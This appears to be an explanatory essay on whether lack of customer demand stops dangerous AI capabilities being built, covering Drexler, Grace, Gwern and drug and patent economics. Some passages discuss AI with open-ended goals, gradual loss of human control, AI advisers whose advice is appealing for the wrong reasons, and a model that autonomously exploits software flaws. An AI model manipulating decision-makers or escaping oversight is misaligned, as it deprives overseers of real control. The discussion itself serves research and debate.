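# Does lack of demand mean dangerous AI capabilities will not be built?

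## What is a demand-based argument about AI?

A demand-based argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is an argument that developers will not build some kind of AI because customers do not want it. The simplest example is that nobody will build an AI that pursues its own long-term goals, because customers want their own goals served and would not pay for such a system. Much of the worry about advanced AI involves roughly this kind of system, so the argument, if it works, removes a good deal of that worry without any need to examine the technology itself. Some sceptics ask why companies would suddenly start making products that nobody wants.

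The same reasoning extends to any dangerous capability, meaning anything an AI system can do that could cause mass harm, whether through human misuse or the system's own actions. How well the reasoning supports its conclusion depends on what counts as "demand" and how strong the conclusion is.

### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Building the capability is costly.
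2. Only buyers cover the cost.
3. No buyer wants this capability.
4. So nobody will build it.

The claim about cost is well supported for frontier models, which are the most capable models of their time. Developers make an AI model by training it: a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, over a vast number of examples until the model performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The initial stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Someone has to approve spending on this scale and will want to know what the money is for.

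Definitions of frontier AI differ in how closely they track cost. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability and sets no fixed threshold for computation. California's Senate Bill 53, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), sets the threshold at training that takes more than 10^26 operations. Because computation costs money, that threshold roughly corresponds to a minimum training cost. A definition based on capability implies no fixed cost, since an ability that was very expensive to reach one year may be affordable a few years later.

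The claim that only buyers cover the cost is about which companies survive as much as what motivates them. A company can let its engineers build what they like for a while, but it has to pay for chips and salaries, and a rival that spends the same money on something people want will outgrow it. In this form, which is the strongest, the argument relies on competition for revenue and does not require developers to be prudent or well-meaning. It does require that buyers pay for the capability in question. A firm can spend the profits from a popular product on something its customers never asked for, and then the conclusion does not follow even though buyers have covered the cost.

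It seems nearly certain that no buyer wants an AI with its own goals, but customers may well want one that plans far ahead, persists through obstacles and works unsupervised. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives creating files, acting on the web and delegating to other agents as examples of such steps. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), economic incentives strongly favour agents over systems that need a person to manage every decision. Whether developers can reliably make systems persistent without giving them unwanted goals is a technical question that customer surveys can't answer. Because a narrow description of the capability will turn up no buyers and a broad one will turn up thousands, forecasters have to settle the description before they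 look for demand.

The argument also relies on an assumption missing from the list, that developers get only the capabilities they set out to build. If that assumption is false, the conclusion can be false even when all three premises are true. Bengio and colleagues define emergent capabilities as ones that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about how the training works. Other capabilities are more predictable by-products of something customers did want. In *Claude Project Glasswing*, a page about a security programme, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls one model's strength in cybersecurity "a direct result" of its broader ability with software. Nobody has to pay separately for a dangerous capability that arises this way.

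### Four claims of different strength

"Nobody will build it" can mean several things, and evidence that sinks one reading may leave another untouched.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity claim | Nobody will build a capability that lacks demand | One capability that somebody built with no buyer in view |
| Budget claim | Nobody will build a capability that lacks demand if it is expensive | One expensive capability that somebody built with no buyer in view |
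| Delay claim | Developers will build a capability that lacks demand later than one that has it | Capabilities without demand arriving as early as equally difficult ones with it |
| Sufficiency claim | Somebody will build any capability for which demand is strong | Strong, lasting demand and still no capability |

The necessity claim is the boldest and the easiest to refute, because one clear counterexample is enough. If the counterexample is inexpensive, such as a hobby project, someone who held the necessity claim can reasonably fall back on the budget claim. People do spend evenings and small sums on things that nobody will ever buy, but that doesn't show that they would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on them.

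The budget claim's weak point is the word "expensive". If it means "more than anyone would spend without buyers", the claim is true by definition, so the forecaster has to fix a figure for the threshold in advance. Costs can also fall. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. They add that distillation needs a stronger model to imitate and so cannot directly advance the frontier. Publishing a model's weights lowers the cost further, because anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and a newcomer pays only for the alteration. A capability that the budget claim rules out this year can therefore fall below the threshold later, after which only the delay claim applies to it.

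The claim that lack of demand delays a capability is of little use to a forecaster without an estimate of the delay, since six months and thirty years would both satisfy it. One case cannot settle the claim either, because a fair test compares capabilities that lack buyers with equally difficult ones that have them. That comparison is difficult because it is hard to judge how difficult a capability is to build before it exists.

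The argument above does not rely on the claim that demand is sufficient for a technology to be built, but its critics tend to. Anyone who replies that autonomous agents are coming because businesses want them has not asked whether developers know how to build them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* comes close to this when it describes the shift towards such systems as "driven by inexorable economic incentives". Yet patients and health services have wanted a cure for Alzheimer's disease for decades, with money to spend, and have not got one. In *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, the economists Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) accepted that demand is necessary for innovation but denied that it is sufficient, which is coherent because the two claims are separate.

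### What counts as demand

From here on, "demand" means the willingness of identifiable buyers to pay for what a capability does. Curiosity, prestige and ideology can also lead people to spend money, but this definition excludes those motives.

The definition of demand is narrow because a broad one would make the necessity claim true by definition. If demand covered every motive for spending money or time, a billionaire who funds a machine for glory would have a demand for glory, and a physicist who builds one out of curiosity would have a demand for answers. Everything people build takes somebody's money or time, so everything they have ever built would have had demand behind it. The necessity claim would then be useless, because the only way to find out whether a capability lacked demand would be to wait and see whether anyone built it. This problem occurs in the economics of invention,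 where most of the studies that Mowery and Rosenberg examined used a notion of "demand factors" so broad that it included influences that belong under other headings.

One can also rig the test by defining demand too narrowly. Teubal and Twiss (1979), in *On User Needs and Need Determination*, point out that innovations involving a new product come before the markets and demand curves for them, and respond to needs that are vaguer than a market. If demand required an existing market, nearly every new product would lack it, and the claim that demand is necessary would be trivially false. So demand can exist before anyone is buying, as long as someone could say, before the work starts, what kind of buyer would pay and for what use.

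The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the guide that statisticians in many countries follow when they count research spending, helps distinguish buyers from other payers. It divides research funding into exchange funds, which buy results that the performer must deliver, and transfer funds, such as grants and gifts, which require no good or service in return and give the funder no significant rights over the outcome. Ordinary customers provide exchange funds, and their spending is demand in the plainest sense.

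When a ministry buys an AI system for its own use, the purchase counts as demand, but a research grant from the same ministry does not. US law makes nearly the same distinction. Under the United States Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), a federal agency must use a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire something for the government's "direct benefit or use". Grants are for cases where the agency mainly wants to support or stimulate an activity that serves a public purpose. The type of agreement is good evidence of the agency's purpose, but not proof, because an agency may also choose a procurement contract whenever it judges one appropriate. When the two differ, the purpose determines whether the spending counts as demand.

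*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists commercial value, military advantage and the pursuit of utopian ideals among the motives for building powerful AI agents. Because government purchases count as demand, a dangerous capability that an army wants to buy has demand, and the argument gives no reassurance about it. A critic also can't use that capability as a counterexample to the necessity claim, but could use a group that builds the same thing to bring about utopia.

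Investors are harder to classify. The OECD counts equity and venture capital as a firm's internal funds, alongside its retained profits. That classification also fits here, because a shareholder buys part of the company and may have no use for what its models do. But investment is a bet on demand, so it counts as evidence of customers' demand if the investor or the company can name the future customers and what they would pay for. Money raised on a general claim that AI "will change everything" belongs with the other motives.

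Grants and philanthropy do not count as demand. Neither does most crowdfunding, except where backers get a discount on the new product, which makes them customers who have paid early. Profits from other products do not show demand for a new one either. When an institute spends its sales income on research, the OECD treats the money as the institute's own, because the purchasers did not intend to fund research. Similarly, someone who subscribes to a chatbot to draft letters shows demand for drafting letters, not for whatever else the company does with the fee.

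### Capability, product and deployment

A capability is something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone sells or uses it. A product is what a company offers to customers, usually a model combined with other components. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a product that adds a chat interface, web access and other parts. Deployment means putting a system to use, either externally, for customers or the public, or internally, for the developer's own purposes.

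Buyers affect a company's products more directly than its models' capabilities. This is because a model already has its capabilities when training ends, and the company can decide afterwards which of them to sell.

Claude Mythos Preview is a recent case of a capability that existed before a product did. Anthropic opened an early version to its own staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to check that the model would not damage the company's internal systems. In April, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely for that reason, the company decided against general sale and gave access to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. A public version, Fable 5, followed on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level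 model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, the version for approved users, but automatically passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, to withhold part of what the underlying model can do.

Anthropic held the model back because of the risk, not because of a shortage of buyers. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. The episode is therefore not a counterexample to the necessity claim, but it shows that a capability can exist, and be widely used inside a company, for more than three months before the public can buy anything built on it.

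A lack of buyers could produce the same pattern. A company that discovers an unwanted ability in its new model may decline to sell it, but the weights will still be on its servers, where staff can run them and a thief can copy them. Internal use counts as demand if the model writes code that the company would otherwise pay engineers to write, but not if the company keeps the model running only to see what it can do. Outsiders will often be unable to tell which is happening, or whether the model is being used at all. Bengio and colleagues single out internally deployed systems as ones the public and policymakers know especially little about. Unwanted capabilities are least likely to appear in the products companies sell, so a forecaster who watches only those products could miss them.

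## Who has argued that dangerous AI will not be built because nobody needs it?

Several writers have pointed to a lack of demand, but hardly any of them claim outright that dangerous AI will not be built because nobody needs it. Most predict a delay, or argue that a certain kind of AI would be a bad purchase and leave open whether somebody will build it anyway. They also have different kinds of AI in mind. Some mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Others mean a system with open-ended goals of its own, or a machine that would ruin whoever switched it on.

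### People are already cheap

The bluntest version of the argument is that nobody needs artificial general intelligence because the world already has billions of human ones. Many of them will take on any clearly defined intellectual task for a few dollars an hour. Nobody complains of a shortage of humans, and few people who want to improve the world propose raising the birth rate. If seventy billion people would achieve little more than seven billion do, a few billion artificial minds would also add little, and an AGI would be expensive without being very useful.

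An AGI might be far cleverer than most people, but defenders of the argument reply that progress depends more on tools than on cleverness. A genius born among Bronze Age smiths would still have lacked furnaces hot enough for steel, and the mines and trade routes to supply them. A brilliant spacecraft design still needs rare metals and years of construction, and a new cancer treatment still needs trials in patients. An AGI would also have to prove itself by acting in the world, and the people who own the laboratories and factories have little reason to hand them over to an untested machine.

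That last step, that the project needs resources their owners will not release, is a form of the budget claim. The earlier steps support the premise that no buyer wants an AGI, and they are the weak part because they depend on artificial minds costing as much as human ones, thinking at the same speed and finding it just as hard to work together. Software can be copied and run faster, and the copies can share what they learn. Buyers would want a system no cleverer than an ordinary clerk if it did the clerk's work for a tenth of the wage.

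The point about tools is sounder, but it shows only that the value of intelligence is limited. Choosing the right experiments matters more when they are slow and expensive. The same reasoning would also imply, wrongly, that nobody should bother to hire good scientists.

### Services could do the same work

Drexler (2019) gives the most developed version of the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Instead of a single general agent, Drexler proposes AI services, which are many task-focused systems that together do what the agent would do. One service develops new services, so the collection can grow to cover any task that people ask for. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of the report (2019) illustrates the idea with a future version of Google Translate that outperforms every human translator but only translates. Evolution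 had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers built a separate machine for each (the car, the crane and the gun).

Drexler uses "AGI agent" to mean a single opaque system that improves itself and is likely to pursue goals in the outside world. He argues in one chapter that such agents "offer no compelling value" and responds to two arguments that they are unavoidable.

One argument is that AI capable of improving AI would almost inevitably become such an agent. Drexler replies that AI can speed up AI research as other tools do. Researchers use one system to design or train another, and no system has to modify itself.

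The other is that AGI agents would be uniquely valuable. Here his reasoning is about demand:

1. People value an AI system for the tasks it performs.
2. No single task needs every ability that an AI could have.
3. Meeting a general demand for new tasks requires a general ability to develop new services.
4. Automated AI development can supply that ability without an AGI agent.

If Drexler is right, an AGI agent would offer buyers nothing that AI services don't already provide. He adds that services have practical advantages. Engineers can test components separately, reuse the reliable ones and have competing systems look for faults in each other's proposals. Services also grow out of ordinary software development, while most people think a self-improving agent would need conceptual breakthroughs.

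In the same chapter, Drexler concludes that "it seems likely that AGI will, in fact, be realized unless actively prevented". He expects scientific curiosity and "long-standing aspirations" to encourage the development of AGI agents, although he considers military competition, economic competition and the improvement of human welfare to be stronger drives. He also recognizes that services would make them easier to build, since a service that can build any AI system can build an AGI agent. A budget claim about such agents would therefore weaken as services improved. Drexler does hold a version of the delay claim, that AGI agents will "follow rather than lead" the use of superhuman AI. The delay matters to him because people could by then have superhuman help with security.

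Alexander found most of this persuasive but could not see why there would be no pressure to build the agent. Suppose a planning service proposes ways to make paperclips, a person checks them, and output rises by 10 per cent. If an agent acting on its own would do much better, people would have a reason to build one. He also wondered whether some tasks need general intelligence. For example, planning a defence against nuclear attack seems to call for common sense, and there are few past cases to learn from.

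Drexler answers that a system with broad knowledge and common sense can still be a service. He calls agents that are artificial, intelligent and general "surely useful", and counts them among the services. This protects his argument but narrows it. Once "service" includes general agents that work on assigned tasks, only systems with open-ended goals lack buyers, so the argument gives no reason to rule out autonomous AI in general.

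#### Would competition force people to hand over control?

Competition might force people to let AI make large decisions even if nobody wants it to. In a separate chapter, Drexler accepts this for tactical decisions. A missile defence system or a trading program has to react faster than a person can, so whoever insists on human approval may lose. He thinks quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions. If an AI system can make an excellent decision, it can also suggest several excellent options for a person to choose from. Strategies made slowly can still include fast responses. For example, the United States planned its nuclear strategy over decades, and the plan allows for an immediate counterstrike. He therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

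This claim is about how people will use AI, and we can infer little from it about which capabilities will exist. A system good enough to write a government's strategic options has the abilities needed to pursue one of them. The safeguard is also weaker than it looks. Drexler allows that a leader short of time could scan the options and make "a quick, gut choice". The leader would keep formal authority, but the system that wrote the options would have made most of the decision. Drexler answers that developers need not train AI advisers to get their advice accepted, though he concedes that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons.

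#### How Drexler's view changed

By 2023, large language models had weakened one part of Drexler's case. These models learn from vast amounts of text, and a single one can do many kinds of task, so he now thought a general agent would be easier to build than he had supposed. He still thought AGI agents added little of value, and he still expected somebody to build them, as he had in the 2019 report.

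Drexler's later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), treats intelligence as a resource that people can direct through organised workflows. Some systems generate plans, people choose among them with advice from other systems, and specialised systems carry out tasks with fixed budgets and limited authority. Drexler argues that no undertaking, however ambitious, requires "free-running agents pursuing open-ended objectives", but he grants that people may develop such agents. He states that he is comparing options and not making predictions. The restatement therefore makes none of the four claims, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a forecast that AGI agents will never exist.

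### Useful models might remove the need for agents

*Why I'm Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk*, a 2022 post, argued that companies could build satisfactory products without sophisticated, potentially dangerous agents, because relatively simple models could already perform a wide array of tasks. Commercial pressure would then favour smaller, faster models that are easier to audit, each distilled from a general model for a particular job. Industries would adopt them slowly, because industries change their practices slowly. The author could not see this path leading to a high risk of human extinction in the next decade or so, and was not worried about the next 10 to 20 years.

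This forecast of a 10-to-20-year delay is more useful than most claims of delay because it includes a number. Counting from 2022, the period ends between 2032 and 2042, so it is too early to know whether the forecast is right. The author accepted that such tools might eventually become dangerous, but wanted to show that researchers had time to train new people and build institutions.

A commenter objected that many competent services interacting with each other could be dangerous without any single agent. The commenter also argued that laboratories would not stop pursuing AGI just because lesser models were useful. Several were already pursuing it openly with investors' money. A second commenter replied that this funding would depend on how much the project cost.

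The author mostly agreed with both objections and conceded that people would "continue to push the capability frontier beyond what is directly useful". The author thought the remaining disagreement was about timing, but the concession removes most of the reason to expect a delay. If laboratories make models more capable than is useful, we cannot predict from usefulness when dangerous ones will arrive. A long delay would then have to come from something else, such as technical difficulty or a shortage of funds.

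Another commenter pointed out that the forecast has to hold for every laboratory, because even if most were content with narrow products, one incautious exception would be enough to make it wrong. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of building a dangerous agent during the period. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. Real laboratories watch each other and share investors, so their decisions are not independent and the true figure could be considerably higher. Still, a claim about what the typical company will find worthwhile is weak evidence about what an unusual one will do.

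### Nobody gains from a ruinous machine

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) notes that nobody is under any pressure to build the many possible machines that have no value, such as one that spreads caviar on roads. Grace argues that an AI that would probably destroy the world whenever someone gave it a task belongs in the same category, since it would be worse than useless to the people who made it. People might make it by accident, but "there is not some deep economic force pulling us to make" it.

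Of the arguments here, this one is closest to the necessity claim, but it differs from the demand argument because Grace asks whether a machine is worth building for its creators, all things considered. That includes their curiosity and ambition as well as their revenue, so a motive other than money does not automatically defeat the argument. However, the argument works only if the creators know what they are building and suffer the consequences. Grace acknowledges that the people in charge may be wrong about the danger, or that the harm may arrive late enough that they prefer "a shot at scientific success" to a part of the future.

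Grace sets out some simple games that help show how large these exceptions are. Two makers each decide whether to build, and any maker that builds loses 1 unit. If only one builds and the world survives, the builder takes 10 units from the other. If either builds, there is some chance of ruin, in which case both lose 10 units in addition to any loss from building. The table gives the average result for one maker.

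| Chance of ruin if anyone builds | Neither builds | I build alone | The other builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

If there is no chance of ruin, each maker does better by building, whatever the other does, as in the usual picture of an arms race. If ruin is certain, each always does better by holding back. If the chance of ruin is 50 per cent, each does best by copying the other, so both can hold back if each trusts the other to do so.

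With the same payoffs and a chance of ruin *p*, a maker who builds alone gets 9 − 20*p* on average, which is positive only when *p* is below 45 per cent. If the other maker is building anyway, joining in gives −1 − 10*p* on average and holding back gives −10, so joining is better until *p* reaches 90 per cent. Grace's comparison with worthless machines therefore holds without qualification only when *p* is above 90 per cent. Between 45 and 90 per cent, whether it holds depends on what each maker expects the other to do.

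Makers decide whether to build based on their own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at roughly 5 to 10 per cent. A maker in this game who believed the risk was 10 per cent would expect to gain 7 units by building alone, and would go ahead even if the true risk were 95 per cent. Having several makers makes this worse, because the one with the lowest estimate builds first.

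A similar problem arises when makers escape part of the loss. Suppose a maker counts only a fraction *s* of the loss from ruin, perhaps because it is decades away. Building alone is then worthwhile whenever *p* is below 0.9 ÷ (1 + *s*). This threshold is 45 per cent for a maker who counts the whole loss and 90 per cent for one who ignores it.

Grace says that she made up the numbers and that human extinction would be much worse than ten times the cost of the research. Correcting for this strengthens her argument considerably. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 units instead of 10, a developer who considers the whole loss should refuse to build alone once the risk exceeds about 0.9 per cent, far below what the surveyed researchers believed it to be. The argument therefore gives developers a strong reason not to build if they take the danger seriously and expect to suffer from it. It offers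 little protection from developers who think the AI is safe, who are also the most likely to build it.

Grace argues that people can choose to slow AI down, but she does not predict that they will. She also rejects the claim that demand is enough to get a technology built, and lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution.

### Specialists may outperform generalists

The most recent of these arguments returns to usefulness and leaves danger aside. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including machine learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that AGI is the wrong target for the field. They argue that human intelligence only looks general to us because we cannot see what we are bad at. For example, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, plays badly compared with an ordinary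 chess program.

Their economic argument is that, when systems compete for limited resources, one that uses its computing power on a single task should beat one that spreads the same power over many. Training on several tasks at once can also make a model worse at each of them when the tasks conflict. They therefore expect buyers to neglect models that are too expensive, unreliable or inaccurate for the task. Their main example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers built it for that purpose. They conclude that separate AIs should handle tasks as different as protein research and laundry.

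The paper also relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method is best for every possible problem. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the theorem covers all conceivable problems, most of which have no pattern and are of no interest to anyone. The problems people pay to solve have a lot in common, and skill at one often carries over to another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure. They also describe models that send each query to a specialised part of the same network. A customer would experience such a model as one general system, so a product can be general even if its parts are specialised.

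Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting well in every computable environment. They consider the human brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that real brains never have enough of these, so they handle only a tiny fraction of possible tasks. Both sides could be right about the brain, but that would not settle what companies will build, because a machine limited to the tasks humans can learn would still be general enough to do most paid work.

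Goldfeder and colleagues argue for what the field ought to aim for, but they do not forecast that developers will not build AGI. Their economic argument implies that general systems will lose customers, which is a claim about products. They do not promise safety either. They say that they do not consider generality "bad", and the target they propose is an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. A specialist can be dangerous as well. A system that only found weaknesses in software, or only designed toxins, would fit their recommendations and could still do mass harm.

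### Agents may be worth more than tools

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern directly opposes this view in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that customers want the AI agents that others say have no buyers. The essay responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who later co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. A tool works out which action would best serve some purpose and shows the result to a person, while an agent also takes the action. If developers can separate the calculation from the action, they can sell the calculation alone.

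Gwern gives two reasons why this arrangement will not last. The economic one is that people are slow. If a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, making the machine infinitely fast can only double the speed of the whole process. If the person accounts for a tenth, the limit is a factor of ten. So the better the machine gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. In chess teams that paired a human with a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the human partners mostly picked among the program's suggestions, and by around 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

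The other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next or how long to think about a question will learn more from the same resources. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can act as a tool by declining to act, so it does at least as well where action is useless and better where action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back. It also compares only the best performance each could reach. Buyers care about the worst case too, and may prefer a slightly inferior tool that cannot empty the company's bank account.

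Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". This leans towards the sufficiency claim and shares its weakness, since pressure to adopt agents doesn't give anyone the knowledge to build them. An older post, *Tools want to become agents*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the plan should use the person's most effective resources. The AI itself may be the most effective of these, so its best advice could be to let it act.

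#### Can both sides be right?

Gwern's claim that buyers want systems that act and Drexler's claim that they have no use for systems with open-ended goals are largely compatible, because the two use "agent" differently. Gwern means a system that acts without waiting for approval. Drexler focuses on how broad a system's goals are and how far into the future they reach. A trading program, for example, has to trade without human approval because people are too slow. But its developers can do all the training and choose the strategy before they switch it on, and they can limit its aim to predicting the next price. The firm then gets the speed it wants from a system without open-ended goals.

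Goals tend to widen as people delegate more. The owner of one restaurant can dictate every recipe. With thousands of employees, the owner has to give managers a general aim, such as good food at a reasonable cost, and let them work out how to achieve it. An investor with shares in a hundred companies asks for little except profit. At each stage, supervision takes more attention than it seems to be worth. Companies that use AI will face the same temptation to delegate, and a long series of sensible decisions to supervise less could produce something close to an AI with broad goals, even if no customer asks for one.

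On this view, narrow services come first and broader agents follow as supervision becomes the bottleneck. This is again an argument that broader agents will be delayed, for no fixed length of time. The example of the chess teams suggests that cooperation between people and machines can last for years and still be temporary.

### Does anyone ask whether demand is necessary?

Most of this dispute concerns the premise that no buyer wants the capability. Drexler defends something like this premise for AGI agents, and Goldfeder and colleagues do so for general systems. Gwern denies it for systems that act. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) deny it even more directly in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies their book on the dangers of AI. They write that laboratories are trying to make AI more agentic because "it makes business sense", as users want it and investors are excited about it.

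The argument also assumes that only buyers will pay for development. This premise gets far less attention than the one about demand, though the conclusion depends equally on both. Whether Gwern or Drexler is right about demand may matter less than it seems. If Gwern is right, the argument fails for agents, but that doesn't tell us whether capabilities without buyers will be built. Drexler thinks AGI agents have little to offer customers, yet he still expects somebody to build them.

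When these writers do consider AI built without buyers, they usually give it a sentence or two. Drexler mentions curiosity and old aspirations but calls other motives more powerful. Alexander reads him as assuming that someone will eventually build a dangerous agent "if only for the lulz", meaning for fun. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post about the planning abilities of language models, predicts that people will make agents anyway "because ML researchers love making things". Grace allows that some makers may want scientific success. A commenter in the 2022 thread went a little further and asked how the price would affect a laboratory's willingness to build AGI before simpler models made money.

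These remarks all point to motives that the narrow definition of demand excludes, which is enough to cast doubt on the necessity claim. They weaken the budget claim much less, because people who love making things still need money to pay for a frontier training run.

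## How well does demand predict which technologies get built?

Demand predicts fairly well where inventors put their effort, but it predicts less well whether they succeed. Economists have measured the link between demand and invention since the 1960s, first with patents and later with medicines. Nearly all of their evidence comes from markets that already had buyers, whereas the argument about dangerous AI concerns capabilities without buyers.

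### Patents and investment

Inventors in American railways seem to have followed money rather than new knowledge. In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962), the economist Jacob Schmookler compared railway patents with railway investment over about a century and found that the two rose and fell together. Investment peaked in 1911 and patents in 1912, and both then declined as cars and lorries took the traffic. The timing suggests that the inventions were not causing the investment. Patents usually changed direction one to three years after investment did, and even allowing for the time the Patent Office took to grant them, invention rose and fell no earlier than investment.

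Schmookler's 1966 book, *Invention and Economic Growth*, extended the test to as many as 23 industries. For each industry, he counted patents on the equipment it used, regardless of who invented it, and compared the count with the industry's investment. Differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 per cent of the differences in patents. An industry that invested twice as much had about twice as many patents on its equipment.

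Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, repeated the exercise on 245 manufacturing industries and found a weaker relationship. His team read 15,112 patents that 443 large companies had received in 1976 and 1977, and worked out which industries would use each invention. Investment accounted for 54 per cent of the differences in equipment patents, and doubling investment was associated with roughly 60 per cent more patents. Spending on materials accounted for only 15 per cent of the differences in patents for industrial materials.

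Scherer then counted patents by the industry that produced them. An industry's sales alone accounted for 24 per cent of the differences in patent counts. He had also sorted the industries into seven groups by how rich their technical knowledge was. Electronics and organic chemistry were in groups of their own, while sugar refining and cement were among the "traditional" technologies. Adding those groups raised the figure to 81 per cent. Inventors respond to demand but also to how easy it is to invent in a field, so a forecaster who looks only at demand could miss the larger influence.

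Schmookler and Scherer at least measured money that companies had spent. Other researchers studied innovations firm by firm and concluded that demand "calls forth" innovation. When Mowery and Rosenberg reviewed this work in 1979, they judged many of its conclusions invalid. Part of the problem was the overly broad definition of demand discussed earlier, which counts a need as demand even when nobody is offering to pay.

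Mowery and Rosenberg also objected that researchers had chosen their cases by outcome. Suppose 90 of 100 projects have willing buyers and ten projects succeed purely by luck. On average, nine of the ten successes will have buyers, and someone who studies only successes will conclude that demand explains them. But 81 of the 90 failures will also have buyers, the same 90% rate, so demand does not explain which projects succeeded.

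### New medicines and the size of their markets

Medicines offer a cleaner test because regulators record every new one and illness varies with age. Economists usually report the result as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1 per cent change in another. If the elasticity of new drugs to market size is 0.5, a market that grows by 10 per cent gets about 5 per cent more new drugs.

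Demand's effect on drug development is hard to measure because a good drug creates its own market. Sales and innovation would rise together even if companies ignored demand, so economists look for changes in market size that the drugs themselves didn't cause.

*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) used the ageing of the American baby boomers to study how market size affects drug development. Acemoglu and Linn calculated how much people of each age spent on each of 33 categories of drug, held those spending patterns fixed, and estimated how population and income alone would have changed each market from 1970 to 2000. Markets for drugs that young people take shrank, those for drugs that middle-aged people take grew, and approvals of new drugs moved the same way. A potential market 1 per cent larger was associated with about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs.

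The elasticity of 4 measures the response to growth in the potential market. Actual use of drugs also grew by about 4 per cent for each 1 per cent of growth in the potential market, perhaps partly because better drugs attracted more patients, so the response to growth in the actual market was roughly one for one. The result also depends heavily on antibiotics. Without them, the estimate for new drugs fell to 1.7 and Acemoglu and Linn could no longer distinguish it from zero. Leaving out any other single category made no such difference.

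In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) compared drug sales in 14 countries between 1997 and 2007 with the number of new active ingredients in each class of drug. Because new drugs can themselves raise revenue, they used only the part of revenue predicted by national income, population and deaths from the relevant diseases. Their preferred elasticity was 0.23, which means that a market 10 per cent larger gets 2.3 per cent more new drugs. One more drug requires about $2.5 billion of extra revenue. They suggest that the number of new drugs grows more slowly than the market because a growing market attracts rivals, who push down profits, and because companies have already made the easiest discoveries.

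Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025) review this literature in *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* and put the typical long-run elasticity of innovation with respect to American revenues between 0.25 and 1.5. At those values, a 10 per cent loss of revenue would reduce the number of new drugs by between 2.5 and 15 per cent. Every study in the review found a positive effect, though the reviewers think a reasonable sceptic could question any single estimate.

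#### Which part of invention responds?

Part of the disagreement is about what the studies measure. Acemoglu and Linn controlled for anything that raised or lowered approvals across all categories in a given five-year period, so their main estimate shows how companies divide their effort among diseases. Without this control, the elasticity dropped from about 4 to 0.22. Some of the drop probably reflects other changes over the period, but Acemoglu and Linn warn that total research may respond to total demand quite differently than its composition does. Money may move researchers from one disease to another without producing many more discoveries overall.

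Paying customers also seem to affect development more than science. In 2006 Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, began to cover prescription drugs outside hospital, which enlarged the market for treating diseases of old age. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, compared diseases that the change affected heavily with diseases it barely affected. Substantially greater exposure to the change (one standard deviation) raised drug development by about 20 per cent. Scientific publications rose by about 7 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. For Alzheimer's disease, the number of drug candidates in early testing rose from about 20 to 60, while papers on the disease followed much the same trend as papers on inflammatory skin diseases, which few Medicare patients have.

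Company scientists did publish more, mostly on work connected with clinical trials and products. Scientists at universities and government institutes showed no clear response. This fits an earlier suggestion by the economist Amy Finkelstein that firms keep a stock of feasible products and begin trials when the expected return improves. Demand determines which of these products go to trial, but has less influence on how they became feasible.

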